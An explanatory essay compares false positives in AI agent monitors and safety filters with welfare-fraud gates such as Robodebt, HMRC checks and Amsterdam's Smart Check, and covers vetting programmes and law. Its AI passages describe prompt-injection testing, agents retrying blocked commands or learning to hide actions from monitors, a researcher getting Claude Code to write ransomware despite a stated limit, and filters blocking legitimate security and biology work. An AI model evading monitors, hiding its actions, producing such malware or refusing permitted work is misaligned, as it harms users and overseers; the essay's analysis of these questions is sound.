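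Anthropic also added rules that no user request can override. For example, a user who wants to send code or secrets outside the company has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These rules will sometimes stop honest people, but Anthropic's August article gives no new false positive rate. The third link of the claim therefore holds here, but the fourth remains untested.

Competition can reward strictness too. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Anthropic published these results as a selling point, but they don't measure how much honest work each monitor blocked.

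### How far the comparison with welfare agencies holds

Monitors and welfare gates both look for something rare among a huge number of cases. Both can flag more cases than reviewers can handle, and false positives from both can go unnoticed. When a monitor wrongly blocks Codex and it finds another route, the user may never know, even if the second route is slower or gives a worse result. This harm is much smaller than losing a month's benefit, but it is just as unlikely to lead to a complaint.

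Monitors face different attackers. Some are outsiders who plant instructions for the agent in web pages and emails, so an attack can arrive in the middle of an honest user's work. Stopping the agent then protects the user. A welfare agency also protects the victim when it stops a claim made under a stolen identity, but it usually has to decide first whether the claimant is the victim or the thief.

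The danger can also come from the monitored model itself. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly for agents that are too eager or that misunderstand how much a command will affect, because it had real examples of both. In March it said it had not seen agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. An overeager agent is more like a claimant who makes a mistake than a fraudster, because it isn't trying to get past the monitor. But if it responds to each block by trying a slightly different command, it can start to look like an adaptive attacker within minutes. Both companies therefore stop an agent after repeated blocks, which also ends some honest runs.

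Developers can retrain the agent as well as the monitor. They might teach the agent to ask before deleting anything, which would both prevent harm and reduce false alarms. A tax authority can't retrain its claimants, though it can write clearer letters. But an agent trained to avoid alarms may learn to hide what it is doing.

Developers can also measure false positives far more easily than a benefits agency can. A record of an honest run shows which actions the agent attempted, so developers can replay it through a new version of the monitor without bothering the user. HMRC, by contrast, had to stop people's money and wait for them to prove where they lived. Somebody still has to decide which of the recorded actions were harmless, and a replay can't show how the rest of the run would have gone after a block.

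Customers of AI companies can leave. According to OpenTools, the bank Revolut moved about 2,000 engineers from Claude Code and Codex to a Chinese model that it runs itself. Revolut wanted to save money, not to escape a monitor, but a company that runs its own model also decides how strictly to monitor it. Employees of an AI company have less choice about the systems that watch their agents, so internal monitors may become strict more easily.

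### What would show which way monitors are moving

A developer could run each new version of its monitor on the same saved set of honest and harmful runs and publish the rates of false positives and misses. If attacks were making monitors stricter at honest users' expense, false positives would rise as misses fell, and the reverse would happen if commercial pressure were loosening them. A better detector could reduce both rates.

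The collection would also need new runs, because agents keep taking on longer and more unusual tasks. People should judge whether each action was harmless without knowing the monitor's decision, or they may just agree with it. The developer should also count actions the monitor doesn't check. Otherwise it could enlarge the sandbox, leave the classifier unchanged and report the same error rates, even though the system as a whole had become less strict.

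The timing of changes to a monitor's rules would help identify their cause. Stricter rules after a successful attack would support the claim that attackers push monitors into rejecting honest users, while looser rules after complaints or lost customers would support the opposite prediction. The share of users who switch the monitor off and the number of unattended runs it ends would show how much friction it causes.

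In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent experts work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitors, such as that they cover every internal use of agents and would detect an agent operating without permission. These tests would reveal a monitor that had become too loose. The experts would also need a sample of honest runs to find one that had become too strict.

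In March, Anthropic measured how often auto mode wrongly blocked actions in a set of 10,000 harmless tool calls, and by August it had strengthened the classifier. The most useful missing figure is the August version's rate of wrongful blocks on the same calls. It should be easy to measure, and it would show whether the extra security led to more wrongful blocks for honest users.

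## What lets a gate stop attackers without rejecting honest users?

A gate can stop attackers without rejecting many honest users if it relies on evidence that attackers can't easily fake and if people it wrongly flags lose little while their cases are checked. The operator also has to count the honest people it refuses, which many operators don't do. Every remedy has a drawback. Second checks let some attackers through, payments that continue during an investigation give fraudsters time to collect, and programmes that vet users favour established companies.

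### Counting the honest people a gate refuses

An operator can estimate its false positive rate by taking a random sample of honest cases and seeing how many the gate flags. The sample has to be large because the errors are rare. For a rate p and a margin of error e, at the usual 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

To measure a rate near 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, p is 0.005 and e is 0.001:

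n = 3.84 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.000001 ≈ 19,100

The gate would flag only about 96 of those 19,100 honest cases. A sample of 1,000 would give a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, which is too wide to tell a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.8%.

An AI company can replay 19,000 recorded actions through a monitor overnight. A benefits agency would have to investigate 19,000 families to measure its false positive rate the same way, but it can get a more precise estimate from far fewer by sampling only the claims it refused. Suppose it refuses 10,000 of 1,000,000 claims, investigates 400 of the refusals at random and finds that 200 were honest. So about half of all its refusals, or roughly 5,000, were wrong, give or take five percentage points. Since nearly all the million claims are honest, the false positive rate is about 0.5%, give or take 0.05 points. Investigating 19,000 families would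 take about 50 times the work and give a margin twice as wide. Sampling only refusals works because the agency already knows that it didn't refuse the other 990,000 claims.

The investigators have to find out the truth in each case, though. If they find 200 honest people and 100 dishonest ones, and the other 100 never reply, the honest share could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. An agency that counts people who don't reply as dishonest will report 50%, however many cases it samples. Any fraud the agency missed is among the claims it accepted, so it needs a second sample from those.

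A bank can let a small random share of flagged payments through and wait for complaints to learn which were fraudulent. If it flags 10,000 payments of £50 each and lets 1% of them through, it risks at most £5,000. Thieves gain a 1% chance of getting a flagged payment through, which is hardly worth the effort. An AI company can't do this with requests about nerve agents, so experts would have to read a sample of the blocked requests.

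### Publishing a ceiling

An operator can commit to a ceiling on false positives, as Persona and Turnitin do. It should also set a target for attacks caught, since a gate could meet the ceiling by flagging nobody or the target by flagging everybody, and it should publish both figures and its results against them. When attackers adapt and the gate starts to miss its target, the operator then has to pay for a better detector or announce that it is raising the ceiling or lowering the target.

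A published ceiling can mislead if the operator counts in a flattering way, for example by including actions an agent takes inside a sandbox, which its monitor never has to review. An average can also hide a badly treated group, like the parents in Northern Ireland whom HMRC investigated. Attackers learn little from a ceiling, but a breakdown of catch rates by type of attack would show them which attacks are most likely to get through.

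### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a model, Smart Check, that would flag fewer honest people and find more incorrect welfare applications. It used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which directly stated gender or ethnic background. Any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

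The city trained the model on past investigations, in which caseworkers had labelled applications as worth investigating or not. The table shows how the first version treated Dutch citizens and other applicants. "Honest" here means the application didn't need investigating.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Honest applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
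| Flags that were right (precision) | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

An honest foreigner was much more likely to be flagged than an honest Dutch citizen, yet a flag on a foreigner was more likely to be right. Both were possible because, judging from the figures, caseworkers appear to have labelled about 60% of foreigners' applications as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch citizens'. Some of that difference may have come from prejudice. When groups differ like this, narrowing the gap on one measure can widen it on another.

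The city chose to equalise the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western nationality. The city then retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and to non-Western applicants who hadn't. The gap almost disappeared, although the model became less fair to full-time parents.

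From June to August 2023 the city used the retrained model on all new applications. The bias had now reversed, with Dutch citizens more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations but got more, and these were barely more likely to find a problem than the ones its caseworkers had started. In November 2023 it announced it would shelve the pilot.

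Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A higher threshold would have spared many honest applicants, though a low threshold wouldn't explain why the bias reversed.

Amsterdam had spent hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants and asked a council of welfare recipients for advice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The recipients sharply criticised the project. The pilot was still worth running because it revealed the problem within three months and the city stopped. But the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. Randomly assigning each application to the model or a caseworker would have allowed a fair comparison.

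### Second checks

Suppose a gate wrongly flags 5% of honest users, and an independent second check wrongly confirms 10% of those flags. Out of 10,000 honest users, the first check flags 500 and the second refuses 50, or 0.5%.

The second check helps much less if it relies on the same wrong information as the first. Suppose wrong records caused 400 of the 500 honest people to be flagged, and the second check uses the same records. It refuses all 400, plus 10 of the other 100, so 4.1% of honest people are refused. Michigan had this problem because staff relied on the same averaged wages as the computer.

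A second check also lets more attackers through, as in the two-stage filters on AI models. The operator can catch some of them by making the first check stricter, since a flag there no longer leads straight to refusal.

Institutions often use a person as the second check, but people tend to trust a machine's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. HMRC replaced experienced staff with temporary workers for its child benefit checks, so it probably lost some resistance to wrong suggestions as well as the payroll check.

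*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results from a study of staff who answered calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A computer model gave each case a risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. They could also compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

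A manager can measure how much staff defer to the score by slipping cases known to be honest into the flagged pile. If reviewers confirm 30% of those, the second check's error rate is 30%, and the two checks together refuse 1.5% of honest people instead of the 0.5% the agency planned for. Reviewers could also write down their own judgement before they see the score, though this takes longer.

### Payments that continue during an investigation

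Instead of refusing a flagged user, the operator can ask for more proof, delay part of a payment or offer a reduced service. A benefits agency can keep paying until it has proved fraud.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, because a recipient cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on while contesting the decision. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It told judges to weigh what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government.

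Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people who each receive £100 a week, half of them honest, and takes six weeks to investigate them. If it stops the payments, it withholds £300,000 from honest people. If it keeps paying, it gives £300,000 to people who aren't entitled to it. But losing £600 hurts a family with no savings more than it hurts the state. If each pound wrongly withheld does three times as much harm as a pound wrongly paid, the agency should stop payments only when its precision (the share of flagged people who aren't entitled to the money) is above 75%. If it can later recover half of the wrongly paid money, that figure rises to 86%. HMRC's precision in the child benefit rollout was about 39%.

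The sums change when organised criminals use stolen identities. A gang with 1,000 false claims would collect £600,000 in those six weeks, and the agency would probably recover none of it. Once the gang knew the rule, it would file more claims. An agency can limit the losses by holding the first payment on a new claim and any payment to a new bank account, while continuing to pay people whose identity it has already confirmed into the accounts they have used for years. The hold needs a deadline, or honest new claimants will wait for months, as many did in Michigan and California.

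When an AI company sends doubtful requests to a weaker model, wrongly flagging one request can affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic, after a fallback from Fable, the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Even then, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback. Editing the message often helps. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, and they can report a wrong block.

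### Vetting the person instead of the request

A request for code that exploits a security flaw looks the same whether it comes from a hired tester or a thief, so AI companies have started to vet people who need such help. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the filters on the company's general models "block most cyber work" and offers approved security professionals models with weaker filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access.

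| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised break-in tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

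An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team access also has to run background checks and control its testers' devices. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised credential, such as recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. Without such a credential, it needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and proof of recent work.

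These requirements leave out some honest people. A freelancer who applies as an individual can get access for malware analysis but not for break-in tests, even with a client's written permission. A new firm without a credential has to wait a year. Testing firms, which mostly work for clients, need a separate approval from Anthropic for each service they sell. Approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. Anyone refused can apply again after seven days.

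An applicant's country or customers can also count against them. One reason for refusal in the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These are reasonable concerns about where a dangerous tool might end up, but they have little to do with the applicant's honesty.

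The burden is heaviest for small firms because much of the paperwork is the same for firms of any size. If an application takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $1,000 per tester at a firm with two testers and about $27 per tester at a firm with 75.

Vetting can also disadvantage honest people who aren't approved. Suppose 1% of the people who ask for exploit code are attackers, and a vetting programme approves 80% of the honest people and 2% of the attackers. Only about one in 4,000 approved users is an attacker, but the attackers' share of the unapproved group is 4.7%, up from 1% before vetting, because most honest people have been approved. A company that sets its filter by the risk in each group then has a reason to be stricter with the unapproved group, including the honest people still in it.

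OpenAI launched a similar scheme in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had caused friction for people acting in good faith. By April OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the most thoroughly vetted. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises objective criteria and automated identity checks to avoid "arbitrarily deciding" who gets access. OpenAI may still limit customers whose use it can't see, including those whose data it has agreed not to keep. A hospital that needs strict confidentiality might have to give up either some privacy or some access.

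Attackers can try to pass the vetting or steal an approved account. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton (2026) says he was blocked when he asked Claude Code about a new feature of git, a common programming tool. Anthropic approved him within days for work that could serve either defence or attack, but told him that he still couldn't write ransomware. When he tested that limit, Claude Code wrote the ransomware. This was one person's experience of an earlier version of the programme, and Anthropic has since added the levels and stricter security requirements. From 15 December 2026, even Defense users will need a login method that resists phishing, which makes approved accounts harder to steal.

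Companies can also judge accounts without asking for an application. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company uses "a range of account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocks, but doesn't list them. A long record of ordinary use would be an obvious signal, but it would help only established customers, not honest newcomers. A patient attacker could also build up the same record or buy an old account. If the company published its signals, honest users could correct mistakes more easily, but attackers would know what to imitate.

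Life scientists have fewer options than security professionals. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic's improved biology filter still blocked virology and toxicology on Fable 5. Many professionals therefore need special access, which Anthropic offers to verified organisations for their own research. OpenAI admits that its standard filters can cause "high friction" for some researchers, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is limited to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company, and they apply through their account representative. A doctoral student with a good project at a university without such an agreement may have no one to apply through.

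### Notice, reasons and the burden of proof

Someone who receives a notice with specific reasons can correct a mistake before it costs them money. A notice that reads "Our records show that you left Britain on 3 May and did not return" gives them a specific claim to answer, which a general request to prove eligibility doesn't. Fraudsters can also learn from specific reasons which record exposed them. Agencies can reduce this risk by disclosing the fact in dispute without explaining how the score works.

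Appeals help only people who make them. In California, about 6% of those disqualified for not answering requests appealed, and most of them won. Requiring the agency to prove its case also protects people who don't appeal, including those who never open the letter.

Australia has changed several safeguards that failed under Robodebt. The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* examined why government lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the privacy regulator hadn't stopped the scheme. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024 and must publish decisions that raise significant points of law or policy. Under the old rules, rulings against income averaging weren't published.

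Other changes are narrower. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs, but this won't tell a claimant why a program flagged them. The government normally waives small welfare debts, and a 2025 law raised the limit for these waivers from A$50 to A$250. It also retrospectively validated income apportionment, another unlawful method, which officials had used for years to divide a payslip between benefit periods. The Commission had recommended considering a general legal framework for automated decisions, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024.

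The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who can get essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. The authority must tell people that it is using such a system, assess the effect on their rights and assign trained staff to oversee it. The system's design must help those staff stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

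These duties were set to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament and the member states both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

The Act might not have covered some of the worst gates even if it had been in force, because its definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people. Amsterdam's model would probably have counted as AI because it learned from data, but Robodebt's averaging and HMRC's 12-week match were fixed rules and probably wouldn't have. A law about automated decisions in general would protect more people than one about AI.

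Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs of ineligibility, such as savings above the limit. An eligible person's account may still match, because the rules ignore some kinds of savings, including certain compensation payments. Banks may not pass on details of what people buy, and the government has said that staff, not a computer, will decide what to do about a match. The Act also lets the department take debts directly from bank accounts, but only after it examines recent statements and gives the person a chance to object, and the person can also appeal.

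The Act also provides for an independent reviewer, who reports to Parliament on how the department uses the bank checks. If the checks wrongly matched 1% of 8 million claimants, staff would have 80,000 honest people to clear, and pressure to work quickly could lead them to trust the match. The reviewer could detect this by re-examining a random sample of the people whose benefits the department stopped.
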